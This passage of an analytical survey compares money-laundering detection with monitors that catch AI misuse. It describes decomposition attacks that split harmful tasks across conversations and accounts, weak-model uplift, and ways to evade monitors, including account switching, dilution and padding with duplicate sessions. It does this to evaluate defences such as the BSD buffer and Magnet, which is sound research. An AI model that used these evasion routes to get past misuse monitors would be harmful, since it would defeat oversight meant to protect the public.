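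All these results assume someone can see the whole network. A real bank sees only transfers that involve its own customers or pass through its systems. In the smaller simulation, the largest bank could see an average of 7% of its customers' second-order neighbourhoods, and the 50 largest banks together could see 42%. Pooling the data of those 50 banks gave an AUC-ROC of 0.67, the same as with the full network. For the single bank, the score was unreliable even with the full network, so the test cannot show how much the missing data matters.

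### Learning the pattern from confirmed mules

GraphSAGE is a graph neural network, which learns from labelled examples instead of looking for a motif that an expert has drawn. Each node starts with a list of numbers describing it, and in each round the network updates that list using the lists of neighbouring nodes. After three rounds, an account's list draws on information from nodes up to three steps away.

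*Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) applied this approach to five years of retail banking records released by the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, an arm of India's central bank. Of the 94,063 labelled accounts, 2.6% belonged to confirmed mules. The graph includes customers, addresses, postcodes and outside counterparties as nodes, so two accounts can be close together without ever paying each other, for instance if two mules share an address.

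The neural network found 337 of the 373 mules in the test set, a recall of 90%. It wrongly flagged 68 of the 13,737 other accounts, a false positive rate of 0.5% per account. LightGBM, a boosted-tree program that received summaries of each account's activity but not its connections, found 222 mules with 58 false alarms. So the connections seem to help mainly with mules whose own activity is less conspicuous. For a small team of investigators, the simpler programs were at least as good. Of the 100 accounts each method ranked highest, 99 were mules for XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, and 92 were for the neural network.

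*Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) argues that simple models with well-chosen features can match or beat neural networks. Deprez and colleagues' results support this for scatter-gather motifs but not for laundering in general.

The Indian result is impressive, but a smaller share of the model's alarms would be correct at a bank where mules are rarer. In the Indian data, 83% of the accounts it flagged were mules. If only one account in 1,000 belonged to a mule and the error rates stayed the same, a bank with a million accounts would catch about 900 mules and flag about 4,900 innocent customers, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

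The choice of cut-off dates could also have helped the model. Ahmad and Deodhar cut off each mule's history one day before the bank flagged the account, and every other account's history one day before its last transaction. They acknowledge that the model could detect any regular difference between these two kinds of cut-off.

Another problem is that the labels include only mules investigators had already caught. The researchers had to treat every other account as innocent, which trained the model to classify undetected mules as normal. If it flagged one in the test, that counted as a false alarm. The reported recall is therefore only the share of known mules that the model found.

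### Detectors that find what researchers planted

Banks can rarely share customer records, and confirmed cases are scarce, so most researchers use simulated data. Regulators have started to provide such data. Crowdfund Insider's *UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Turing Institute Introduce Synthetic Dataset* describes one dataset, made because realistic transaction data is hard to obtain without compromising customers' privacy.

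A simulator's designers know which transfers are criminal because they put them there, which can make the test circular. If they plant scatter-gather motifs and then test a program that searches for them, a high score shows that the program can find them, but not that real launderers use them. Launderers may also change their behaviour once a bank starts looking for it, which is why *BlazingAML* (2026) describes searching for fixed motifs as insufficient.

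Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TransXion*, tried to measure how much planted templates inflate detectors' scores. They took a graph from the IBM simulator and kept the normal activity, but had an AI agent alter the laundering patterns by adding intermediaries, splitting or merging accounts, and changing amounts and times. A detection program guided the agent towards changes that were harder to spot. One graph neural network's average precision fell from 0.64 to 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well a detector ranks criminal transfers above legitimate ones. It fell to 0.43 when a different kind of detector had guided the changes, so the agent was not just exploiting one model's weaknesses.

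The drop shows that good results on template data can be fragile. But the altered data isn't necessarily more realistic, since the agent was trying to make laundering harder to detect and actual launderers may be less skilled. The objection also applies less to the larger IBM dataset, where about four fifths of the laundering transfers fit none of the simulator's eight named patterns. That may be one reason GARG-AML did so much worse there than on the artificial networks.

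### What a transfer record provides

These methods all start with a great deal of information that the bank has already recorded. The most important is the link, or edge, between two accounts. A bank can't carry out a transfer without knowing which account to debit and where to send the money, so it has a record of the link before anyone looks for smurfing. The ledger has no such record when the organizer hands cash to the acquaintances. An AI company likewise has no record of one user passing an answer to another.

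Amounts provide a second kind of evidence. A mule who receives $7,500 can't forward $20,000 without getting money from somewhere else, and one who forwards only $50 is of little use to the organizer. Starnini and colleagues therefore compare the money entering and leaving the middle accounts. GARG-AML ignores amounts but still requires a record of which accounts are linked by transfers.

Finding these paths also requires accounts that last, because S → A → T is a path only if the account that received the money is recognizably the one that sent it on. A mule can abandon an account after one use, but has to keep it long enough to forward the money, and opening another requires an identity check. Bitcoin users can create a new address for every payment, so investigators first have to work out which addresses belong to the same user.

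## Linking accounts when names are missing: Bitcoin addresses and pooled payment records

Bitcoin's ledger is public, so anyone can search it for the patterns that a bank looks for in its own records, but it contains no names. It lists payers and recipients only by address, a string of characters, and a user's software can create any number of addresses for free.

Investigators can still link many addresses because of how people spend bitcoin. To spend money from an address, the owner must sign with that address's secret key. The owner also has to spend each payment received as a whole. Suppose someone has received 3 bitcoin at one address and 4 at another, and wants to pay a shop 6. Neither payment is large enough, so the transaction takes both as inputs and the buyer signs with both keys. Ignoring fees, 1 bitcoin is left over, which the buyer's software often sends to a new address that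 the buyer also owns, called the change address.

In 2013, Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, in *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, applied two linking rules based on these habits:

- **Shared spending:** all the addresses that provide inputs to one transaction have the same owner.
- **Change address:** if exactly one of the receiving addresses has never appeared in the ledger before, it belongs to the payer. The rule skips newly created coins and transactions that return the change to a paying address.

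If the shop in the example reuses an address, the second rule assigns the new address to the buyer. If the shop's address is also new, the rule has two candidates and assigns neither.

### Five addresses and four transactions

The shared-spending rule can link addresses that never appear in the same transaction. The table shows an example with five addresses, A to E, some of which have received several payments and so can be inputs more than once. Each row gives the clusters (groups of addresses that the rule assigns to one owner) after a transaction.

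| Transaction | Inputs | Clusters afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | {A, B}, {C}, {D}, {E} |
| 2 | B and C | {A, B, C}, {D}, {E} |
| 3 | D and E | {A, B, C}, {D, E} |
| 4 | C and D | {A, B, C, D, E} |

A and E never appear in the same transaction, but a chain of shared transactions connects them. If one person made all four transactions, the rule has recovered that person's whole set of addresses without using a name.

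Suppose instead that A, B and C belong to one person, D and E belong to a stranger, and the fourth transaction was a coinjoin, in which several people combine their payments in one transaction to make it harder to see who paid whom. The rule still puts all five addresses in one cluster, but six of the links are now false, because it pairs each of the first person's three addresses with both of the stranger's. If the two clusters had contained 1,000 and 2,000 addresses, the same transaction would have created two million false pairs. Later transactions can't correct the mistake, because the rule only adds links.

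Meiklejohn and colleagues considered shared spending a "quite safe" sign of common ownership because they thought separate owners would have to reveal their secret keys to each other. In a coinjoin, separate owners can spend together without doing so, since each signs only for their own inputs. As coinjoins became more common, most researchers tried to detect and exclude them, according to *Analysis of Input-Output Mappings in Coinjoin Transactions with Arbitrary Values* (2025). Others list the ways the inputs could have paid for the outputs. Inputs of 3 and 5 bitcoin can be matched fairly clearly to outputs of 3 and 5, but if the two payments are equal, the amounts don't show which input paid for which output.

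*Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023) filtered out coinjoins and applied the shared-spending rule to addresses from fraud and extortion cases. It avoided other rules because they tend to produce false positives, but still found 69 clusters with 1,563 addresses linked to fraudulent online trading.

### A small error rate and a giant cluster

When Meiklejohn and colleagues copied the ledger in April 2013, it contained 12 million addresses. They used shared spending to group the addresses that had ever spent money into about 5.6 million unnamed clusters. To name some of these clusters, they deposited money at exchanges, gambled, and bought coffee and a used CD, because each transaction with a service revealed at least one of its addresses. They identified 1,070 addresses by hand from 344 transactions. After they also applied a refined version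 of the change-address rule, the clusters they could name contained over 1.8 million addresses.

Their first version of that rule labelled more than 4 million change addresses. The researchers had no ownership records to check these against, so they looked for labelled addresses that later received money again, which a single-use change address should not do. About 13% did, mostly because gambling sites such as Satoshi Dice paid winnings back to the address that placed the bet. Excluding those cases lowered the share to 1%, and waiting a week before labelling an address lowered it to 0.17%.

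Even with so few wrong links, the clusters were badly wrong. One contained 1.6 million addresses, including those of the exchange Mt. Gox, the payment company BitPay and the drug market Silk Road. Each wrong link can merge two whole clusters, so a low error rate per link doesn't guarantee a low error rate per cluster. The researchers broke up the giant cluster by excluding two more kinds of transaction and manually removing a few links.

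The 0.17% was probably also too low. If the rule mistook a shop's fresh address for change and the shop never used that address again, the test counted the label as correct. Eight years later, *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) still described the lack of reliable data on change addresses as a major issue, and noted that many studies did not use such addresses.

Two newer methods try to limit false merges. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) describes KeyLinker, which links addresses only when they come from the same public key, the published counterpart of a secret key. One public key can produce addresses in several formats, so this finds some hidden connections without making false merges. But it can't link addresses that the same person created with different keys. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses a neural network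 to look for parts of the ordinary clusters that don't seem to belong together.

### The dispute in court

Police and prosecutors relied on clusters for years without published error rates. This became an issue when US prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed customers' bitcoin to hide its origin. The prosecutors used evidence from Reactor, a tracing program made by Chainalysis. CoinDesk's *Chainalysis Investigations Lead Is Unaware of Scientific Evidence the Surveillance Software Works* (2023) reported that, in a hearing on whether to admit the evidence, Chainalysis's head of investigations could not provide statistical error rates and was not aware of any peer-reviewed research on the program's accuracy.

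An expert from CipherTrace, a rival company, argued that Chainalysis's clusters were impossible to verify and likely to contain both false positives and false negatives, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Chainalysis the Theranos of Blockchain Forensics*. CipherTrace had an interest in criticizing a competitor, but the lack of error rates was a real gap.

The court admitted the evidence and left the defence free to challenge it before the jury, which convicted Sterlingov in 2024. A defence law firm's *Problems with Heuristics in Crypto Tracing* quotes the court's reasoning that much of the tracing could be checked with "public blockchain data, a pad of paper, a pencil, and hours of work". Anyone can check the arithmetic this way and confirm that C and D were inputs to the same transaction, but these checks can't show whether C and D had the same owner.

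### Tests against known owners

That requires the owners' own records, which two recent studies obtained. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared Chainalysis's results with data from three illegal services that police had seized: the mixing service BestMixer and the online markets Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. Accuracy ranged from about 25% to 95%, with fewer than 0.5% false positives. The researchers call this a reliable lower bound, meaning that an investigator can usually trust that an address attributed to one of these services belonged to it, but the list may be far from complete.

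These figures describe a commercial product, not the linking rules alone. According to the consultancy Stout, Chainalysis also uses leaked data, court documents and information from exchanges. Some of these sources may contain names.

*How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) tested the shared-spending rule by itself, using lists of addresses that European cryptocurrency companies had to report by law. Among the reported addresses, the rule never merged two companies, and it linked 71% of the pairs that belonged to the same company. But a single large company accounted for much of this success. When the researchers assessed whole clusters, including addresses that no company had reported, precision (roughly, the share of a cluster that belongs there) was 0.36 and recall was 0.44. For some companies, the rule failed almost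 completely.

The second set of figures seems more relevant to a prosecutor, who has to interpret a whole cluster. The precision could be an underestimate if some companies' reports were incomplete, but that wouldn't explain why the rule recovered such a small share of some companies' addresses. All these tests also concern services with many addresses and a steady flow of payments. The shared-spending rule can't link the addresses of a careful individual who never spends from two of them in one transaction.

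Even a correct cluster may not correspond to one person. Meiklejohn and colleagues treat a company that holds bitcoin for its customers as the controller of all its addresses, so one cluster can hold thousands of people's money. To name someone, investigators usually need help from a business that knows its customers. The researchers argued that large-scale criminals would struggle to stay anonymous because they eventually have to exchange their bitcoin for ordinary money, and an agency with the power to demand records could then ask the exchange who they were.

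Investigators can sometimes link two pseudonyms through a single reused key. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) describes how investigators identified "TheOne", an administrator of Wall Street Market. TheOne used the same PGP key for encrypting messages as "dudebuy", a user of Hansa Market, and the two pseudonyms had nothing else in common. Dudebuy had given Hansa a Bitcoin wallet for refunds, and the investigators could start tracing payments from there.

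### Project Aurora: combining the records of 29 banks

Banks have the opposite problem, because each knows its own customers' names but has only part of the ledger. Even the organizer's bank, which receives the eight acquaintances' transfers, can't see the cash deposits they made at other banks.

In *Project Aurora* (2023), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, tested how much banks would gain from combining their records. The project used synthetic data, so its results concern simulated criminals.

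The simulation contained two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses, who used 29 financial institutions in six countries. BIS planted smurfing and more complex chains of transfers, none lasting longer than 14 days. It then ran conventional alert rules and four machine learning models separately on one institution's records, one country's records, and the records of all six countries.

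With only one institution's records, the rules found at most 25% of the launderers, and machine learning found more than twice as many. The best model, a graph neural network, found about 80% when it had the records of all six countries. Compared with rules at a single institution, most models trained on labelled examples also produced about 40% fewer false positives when each institution worked alone and about 75% fewer with national data. BIS reports only these relative reductions, so it is unclear how many innocent customers the models would have flagged.

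According to BIS's summary, the project found up to three times as many launderers. That figure compares old rules on isolated data with new models on pooled data, so it combines the effects of better models and pooling. A bank could get a large part of the improvement by replacing its rules, without sharing data. The rest, which is still substantial, comes from pooling.

The researchers also looked for ways to pool records without exposing them. They first tried homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, but the encrypted payment records were too large to process. Instead, they encrypted only the identifying details and added random noise to the transaction data. With this method, they found about 75% of launderers when they pooled records across all six countries, and about 60% when they pooled each country's records separately.

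In another version, which used federated learning, the banks kept their records and exchanged only what a shared model had learned from them. This version found somewhat fewer than 70% of launderers and reduced false positives by 40%, compared with 80% for the six-country pool. It was also worse at showing how launderers at different banks were connected. This makes sense, because a model that helps every bank recognize a typical mule still can't show that a particular mule at one bank paid a particular mule at another.

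The simulated records in BIS's *Project Aurora* had no missing fields and used the same format everywhere, which real banks would struggle to match. As of July 2025, the project's web page listed tests in real conditions as an aim of the next phase.

### Project Hertha: five fields and no names

An electronic payment system already handles transfers between many banks, so it could look for patterns without a new pool of data. In 2025, *Project Hertha*, by the BIS and the Bank of England, tested this on synthetic data modelled on British retail payments. The data covered 1.8 million accounts at eight invented banks and 308 million transactions over a year. It included 2,000 laundering schemes that experts designed using ten patterns, including scatter-gather and gather-scatter.

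The payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, and pseudonymous codes for the sender and recipient. The banks had full information about their own customers, including cash and card payments that the system didn't handle. Each side flagged the 1% of accounts that its model ranked as most suspicious.

| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the system's scores |
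|---|---|---|---|
| Known patterns | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New patterns | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All patterns | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Without access to names, the payment system did almost as well as the banks. The best results came from giving its risk scores to the banks, whose own models learned when to rely on them. The scores helped most with schemes that involved many accounts at different banks, and much less with those that used few accounts or mixed several payment methods. BIS calls the overall improvement material but small, which seems fair.

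Hertha also shows how much detection depends on confirmed cases. Models trained on labelled examples found 39% of illicit accounts for the payment system, while those that only looked for unusual behaviour found 6%, and 92% to 95% of the accounts they flagged were innocent. When the trained model flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of them were innocent, but to find 51% of illicit accounts it had to flag so many that 73% were innocent.

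### What happened to Transactie Monitoring Nederland

Dutch banks tried this with real customers. In 2020, ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank set up Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL) to look for patterns that no single bank could see. The five banks together handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*.

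TMNL began with business customers only. Banks sent it the time, value and destination of payments, and replaced company names, account numbers and business registration numbers with codes. According to BIS, TMNL could not link the codes to customers without the banks' encryption key. A pool like this works only if a company that pays through two banks has the same code at both, because otherwise it looks like two companies.

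Dutch law did not let banks hand over their transaction monitoring to a joint body, according to *The EU AML package* by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The government planned to change this with a bill that would also have let financial institutions exchange details of all transactions, ACAMS's *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead With Joint Transaction Monitoring* reported in 2020. The Dutch data protection authority called the approach a "banking dragnet". It objected to monitoring the payments of huge numbers of people and companies who were not suspected of anything, and replacing names with codes did not answer that objection.

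The Dutch plan then came into conflict with forthcoming EU law. According to PONT Data & Privacy's *This means new European law for 'progressive' money laundering approach* (2024), the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, then close to adoption, would allow joint monitoring only for high-risk customers and require supervisors to inspect any joint facility before it started. The Dutch tax publisher Nextens reported that the finance minister, Steven van Weyenberg, told parliament that TMNL did not comply. The banks decided to wind it down in July 2024. O'Donoghue (2024), in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*, attributes the decision to this conflict with the regulation.

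The regulation does not apply until 10 July 2027, according to *European AML/CFT framework*, a page from the Dutch central bank (DNB). It doesn't rule out all cooperation. Projective Group, a consultancy, expects the regulation's "partnerships for information sharing" to create new possibilities (*EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert*, 2025). Dutch banks and the country's financial intelligence unit are exploring what they may share under the current and the new law, according to a paper published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate.

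The restriction to high-risk customers protects most people's privacy, but it is poorly suited to detecting smurfing. An organizer chooses acquaintances with ordinary accounts because no bank considers them risky. Their risk becomes apparent only after someone links the accounts, and the restriction would prevent banks from pooling the records needed to link them. The pool would work better for following up existing suspicions than for finding schemes no bank had noticed.

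### Why the trace has to last

Bitcoin investigators and Hertha's payment system both worked without names by relying on something that stayed the same from one event to the next. In Bitcoin, it is the secret key the owner must use to spend the money. In Hertha, it was the code attached to each account. A name that keeps changing is a bigger obstacle than a false one. If every payment in Hertha had carried a new code, no account would have had a history, and the model would have had to assess each payment almost in isolation.

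People also have a financial reason to keep such a trace, since someone who throws away a Bitcoin key loses any bitcoin still at that address. An AI user, by contrast, can close an account after receiving an answer and still keep the answer.

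## Keeping a running tally for each AI account: the BSD buffer and Magnet

An AI user who keeps the same account leaves a record much like that of a bank customer who keeps making deposits. Some researchers have built stateful monitors that use that record. The simplest follow a single conversation, while others keep a tally for each account across all its conversations.

### Monitors that follow one conversation

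*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* introduced DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks for AI agents, image generators and question-answering systems. Each task has a version split into harmless-looking steps. The lightweight monitor, which achieved the 93% defence rate mentioned earlier, outperformed OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama Guard 4, cut costs by 90%, and still worked when the researchers mixed in large numbers of random tasks. The researchers call the problem "surprisingly easy" when all the steps are in one context.

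A retest a year later was less encouraging. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, turned 582 of the harmful agent tasks into full conversations, all written by one AI model. A monitor that reread the conversation after every message had an AUC-ROC of 0.96 and caught 96% of the harmful conversations while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones. But a monitor with no memory, which judged only the agent's latest message, reached 0.90 and caught 78%. Memory helped less than one might expect, probably because many later steps look harmful by themselves once an agent carries them out.

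Pramod and colleagues also checked when the first alarm came. They counted it as well timed if it fell between the agent's first harmful step and the step that completed the task. The monitor that reread everything raised a well-timed alarm in only 17% of harmful conversations, and the best alternative did so in about half. Almost all the badly timed alarms were early, often during preparatory steps. This scoring is harsh, since an early alarm can still prevent the harm. But other results also suggest that monitors react to alarming subject matter as well as actual harm. On most models, even monitors designed to judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused to take the first harmful step.

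A monitor that scores each message needs a way to combine the scores. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) argues against averaging them. An average can never exceed the highest score in it, so ten messages that each score 0.3 get the same average as one. The paper's formula adds the highest score to measures of how persistent the suspicious messages are and how many kinds of suspicious content they contain. In a test on 10,654 conversations, it caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless conversations. However, the attacks came from a collection of jailbreak prompts, which tend to be more conspicuous than the fragments of a split task.

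### Choosing questions that measure misuse uplift

Brown and colleagues studied a harder case, in which a user spreads the fragments over many conversations but keeps the same account. They assume that the attacker has access to two models: a weak one without safeguards, which runs on the attacker's own computer, and a strong one that refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits the task, the strong model answers the fragments, and the weak model combines the answers. If the weak model could do the whole task alone, the attacker would gain little from the strong one. The researchers therefore measure misuse uplift, the difference the strong model makes:

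uplift = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak)

Here *r*(attack) is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and *r*(weak) is the share the weak model completes alone. If the weak model gets 25% of multiple-choice questions right by guessing and the attacker gets 50% right with help, the uplift is 25 percentage points.

Existing tests were unsuitable for measuring this. Weak models could solve most of the tasks, and two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a well-known test of hazardous knowledge, without refusing. Brown and colleagues therefore built their own test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into several thousand more dangerous ones, then filtered them in three steps:

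- They kept the 4,042 questions to which several strong models gave the same answer, using agreement as a substitute for an expert's answer key.
- They removed the questions that Claude was willing to answer, which left 1,227.
- They kept only questions that weak models usually got wrong. After they also removed some near-duplicates, 50 biology questions remained.

They also made 15 cybersecurity questions, on which the uplift was smaller.

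Splitting the biology questions helped attackers most against models that refused almost everything. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly and at most 18.7% under the conventional jailbreaks, but attackers who split the questions got 50.6% right. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less, and the best jailbreaks got more correct answers from it than splitting did (88.7% versus 82%).

The size of the uplift depends heavily on the attacker's own model. The main attacker used Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weak models the researchers used to select difficult questions, which partly explains its low starting score. When they repeated the test with four much larger open models, the uplift from GPT-5 was zero for Qwen3-235B, which already answered 73% of the questions correctly alone. The uplift was 37 points for Llama 3.1-405B, but that model started from a low score partly because it refused some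 questions. As open models improve, a monitor on a commercial service will prevent less of this kind of harm, because attackers will need the service less.

### A buffer of the 30 most suspicious requests

Single fragments give a detector little evidence of harm. Llama Guard 3, a small model that Meta built to recognize unsafe text, had an AUC-ROC of 0.60 when it judged fragments one at a time, not much better than guessing. Training it on examples from the same attack raised its score to 0.76.

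Brown and colleagues then looked at the account's history. A monitor could reread the latest requests, but a busy user would soon push the older ones out of its limited context. They proposed a buffer instead:

1. The trained Llama Guard gives each request a score for how harmful it looks by itself.
2. The buffer keeps the account's 30 highest-scoring requests, regardless of their age.
3. A language model reads these 30 together, starting with the most harmful, and labels the user harmful or benign.
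4. If the label is "harmful", the service refuses the user's later requests.

The method stores only a few requests and needs only one extra call to a language model. It works only if fragments look at least slightly more harmful than the user's other requests, because otherwise they never enter the buffer.

The researchers tested it on simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier requests. The improvement depended on which model read the buffer. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, the AUC-ROC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but with the trained Llama Guard it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Finding what 30 requests have in common seems to require a more capable model than scoring them one at a time. The innocent users in this test were also unusually hard to clear, because their requests were fragments of ordinary WMDP questions on similar subjects. Someone who asks for recipes and travel advice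 would be easier to clear.

Diluting the harmful requests with innocent ones made detection harder. The table shows precision, the share of alarms that were correct, at 90% recall.

| Share of an attacker's requests that are harmful | Judging single requests | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

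The buffer did much better than judging requests one at a time, but 81% to 87% of its alarms were still false. Brown and colleagues list this figure as the false positive rate, although it doesn't measure the share of innocent users the monitor would flag.

The bottom row is also hard to believe. If these users had at most 400 requests each, as in the described test, and one request in 4,000 was harmful, about nine in ten of the supposed attackers would have sent nothing harmful. No monitor could catch 90% of them from their requests without also flagging most innocent users. The buffer's steady precision may therefore partly reflect how many attackers were in the sample.

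### Know-your-customer rules as an answer to account rotation

The buffer fails if the attacker keeps changing accounts. Brown and colleagues argue that this may be difficult because each new account takes effort and may require another means of payment, and because repeatedly creating and switching accounts may itself look suspicious. They also suggest that AI companies could establish who is behind an account with something similar to the know-your-customer rules that require banks to identify their customers. They leave the design of such checks to others.

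This is a reasonable defense against one person opening many accounts, but it does much less against several people lending out their verified accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues later tried to detect misuse across accounts (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026).

Banks also keep records for much longer than AI companies do, with identifying information kept for up to five years after an account closes. *Beyond Training* (2026), which examines how AI companies could be regulated after they release a model, describes accounts and request logs that a company can trace to a customer, but not full know-your-customer checks. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. Google's standard period is 90 days, or 60 days for certain advanced models. Unless an AI company stored suspicious requests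 separately, a buffer that depended on these logs would lose a fragment after a few months at most.

### Magnet: a checklist for each account

Magnet, a system by Isak and Dressman, records which components of an attack the user has obtained, rather than storing the requests themselves. They argue that nobody can know in advance which harmless-looking message will matter, so a monitor that keeps only the most suspicious messages may discard an essential fragment.

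Experts first write a list of capabilities, which in Magnet are concrete products such as a document or a piece of working code, and specify which of them each type of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's answers and produces a binary vector with one entry for each capability. The entry is 1 if the answers supplied that capability and 0 if they didn't. Magnet combines the vectors from an account's sessions with a logical OR:

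*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₘ

The result, *V*, has a 1 for every capability that appeared in at least one session, so it lists everything the account has obtained. Magnet flags the account when this list contains a chosen share of the components of any one attack.

Suppose an attack has five components, A to E, and the threshold is 60%.

| Session | Supplied in this session | Vector | Inventory | Share of the attack |
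|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10000 | 10000 | 20% |
| 2 | Nothing on the list | 00000 | 10000 | 20% |
| 3 | A and C | 10100 | 10100 | 40% |
| 4 | C | 00100 | 10100 | 40% |
| 5 | D | 00010 | 10110 | 60% |

Magnet flags the account after the fifth session. The second session doesn't dilute the evidence, and getting C again in the fourth adds nothing. An investigator can immediately see that Magnet raised the alarm because the account has three of the five components. If the user had switched accounts for the fifth session, the two inventories would have reached 40% and 20%, and neither would have triggered an alarm.

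Magnet reads the answers and ignores what users say about their purpose, so a cover story can't directly influence its verdict. A refused request adds nothing to the inventory, which should avoid some of the false alarms that Pramod and colleagues found in conversations where the agent had refused.

However, the inventory never shrinks, which could be a serious problem for long-standing customers. Suppose each of the five components has a 1% chance of turning up in any one session of an innocent web developer, independently of the others. After 50 sessions, the developer has a 31% chance of having at least three of them. After 200 sessions, the chance is 98%. The real figures would depend on how specific the experts' list is. A service would probably have to let old entries expire, but a patient attacker could then wait for them to expire.

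### How Magnet compares with two other detectors

Isak and Dressman tested three detectors on 336 scenarios, using the same language model for each. The harmless scenarios came from real ChatGPT conversations and from failed attack attempts. The per-session detector judged every session separately. The compression detector searched all of a user's sessions for the 20 messages that most resembled known attack components, and judged those together.

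The compression detector is based on *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), which tested whether a language model could find an attack by reading the complete log of every session. The model's recall fell by roughly half when the attacks were reworded to look harmless within each session, even though the log fitted easily into its context. Of the methods Azarafrooz compared, only a buffer of the 50 highest-ranked messages kept its recall. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each of two sets, but it suggests that a monitor can do better with a good selection of messages than with the whole history.

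The table gives Isak and Dressman's results. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a detector scores well only if both are high. Magnet's precision is calculated from its F1 and recall.

| Detector | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 84.0% | about 95% | 75.0% |
| Compression | 81.8% | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Per-session | 61.0% | 96.2% | 44.6% |

The per-session detector missed more than half of the attacks, so this is good evidence that combining sessions helps. The evidence that Magnet's checklist is better than a buffer is much weaker. If half of the 336 scenarios were attacks, the three-point difference in recall is about five attacks, which could easily be chance.

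The precision figures are also higher than they would be on a real service, where attackers are rare. With an even split between harmful and harmless scenarios, Magnet's results imply that it flagged about six of the 168 harmless ones, or 3.6%. At the same error rates, on a service with a million users, 1,000 of them attackers, Magnet would catch 750 attackers and flag about 36,000 innocent users, so only 2% of its alarms would be correct. Ordinary users may be easier to clear than failed attackers, but the false positive rate would have to be much lower before a company could block accounts automatically.

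Isak and Dressman argue that Magnet's main advantage is its resistance to manipulation. They took 100 attacks, filled each attack's history with copies of one of its sessions, and measured recall again.

| Copies of the session | Compression | Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

The compression detector did about as well as Magnet or better with 5 to 15 copies. With more copies it did much worse, because the duplicates took up most of its 20 places. BSD's buffer also has a limited number of places, so it may have the same weakness.

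Magnet's recall fell too, from 73% to between 62% and 70%. The language model that reads the answers may have missed more components when there was more text, or its results may vary from run to run. The logical OR doesn't explain the drop, because duplicates can't remove anything already in an inventory. Adding innocent sessions, by contrast, made little difference to any of the three detectors. This contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that such dilution weakens the compression detector.

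The evaluation covers only two types of harm, phishing and an incendiary device. Magnet can detect only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components. The researchers also generated the test attacks from such breakdowns, so the test is partly circular, like the tests on simulated money laundering. A real attacker might divide the task differently or replace a component.

Isak and Dressman assume that each attacker uses one account and doesn't adapt to the monitor. They suggest that future versions could link activity by payment method, device or network address, which are harder to spread across accounts than a user ID.

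### Counting components and adding up deposits

Magnet is the closest AI counterpart to the bank's daily sum. Under the aggregation rule in the eCFR, a bank adds up the cash that one person deposits in a day. Magnet counts the components that one account has obtained. Both compare a total with a threshold, so no single event has to look suspicious. The BSD buffer works more like a bank employee who picks out a customer's oddest transactions and forms an overall impression.

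But Magnet counts distinct components, so a second copy of component A adds nothing, whereas a second deposit of $7,500 moves a customer as far toward the threshold as the first. Dollars are also interchangeable, so one rule covers every structurer, whatever the money is for. Magnet needs a separate list of components for each type of attack, and someone has to keep those lists up to date. A teller can also count cash exactly, while Magnet relies on a language model to judge whether an answer supplied a component.

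Unlike the bank's count, which resets daily, Magnet's count never resets, so people who split their activity can't get a fresh count by waiting until the next day. However, this also lets evidence build up against innocent customers.

Better lists and more accurate reading would not solve the problem of attackers switching accounts. Sun and colleagues, who devised the example of the two identical worlds, tested a monitor supplied with the exact capability each request would provide. When it kept a separate tally for each account and the attacker used a new account for every request, every attack succeeded. When it kept a single tally for the whole service, it could stop every attack, but only by blocking 22% to 25% of innocent requests for the same capabilities.

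## TwinGate: linking requests by their content alone

TwinGate, published in April 2026, compares the text of each request with earlier requests from all users, and blocks the request if it seems to share a malicious aim with one of them. Switching accounts makes no difference because TwinGate doesn't use accounts. It is designed for a stream of untraceable requests, where Magnet and the BSD buffer would have no account to keep a record for.

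### The untraceable stream as a formal problem

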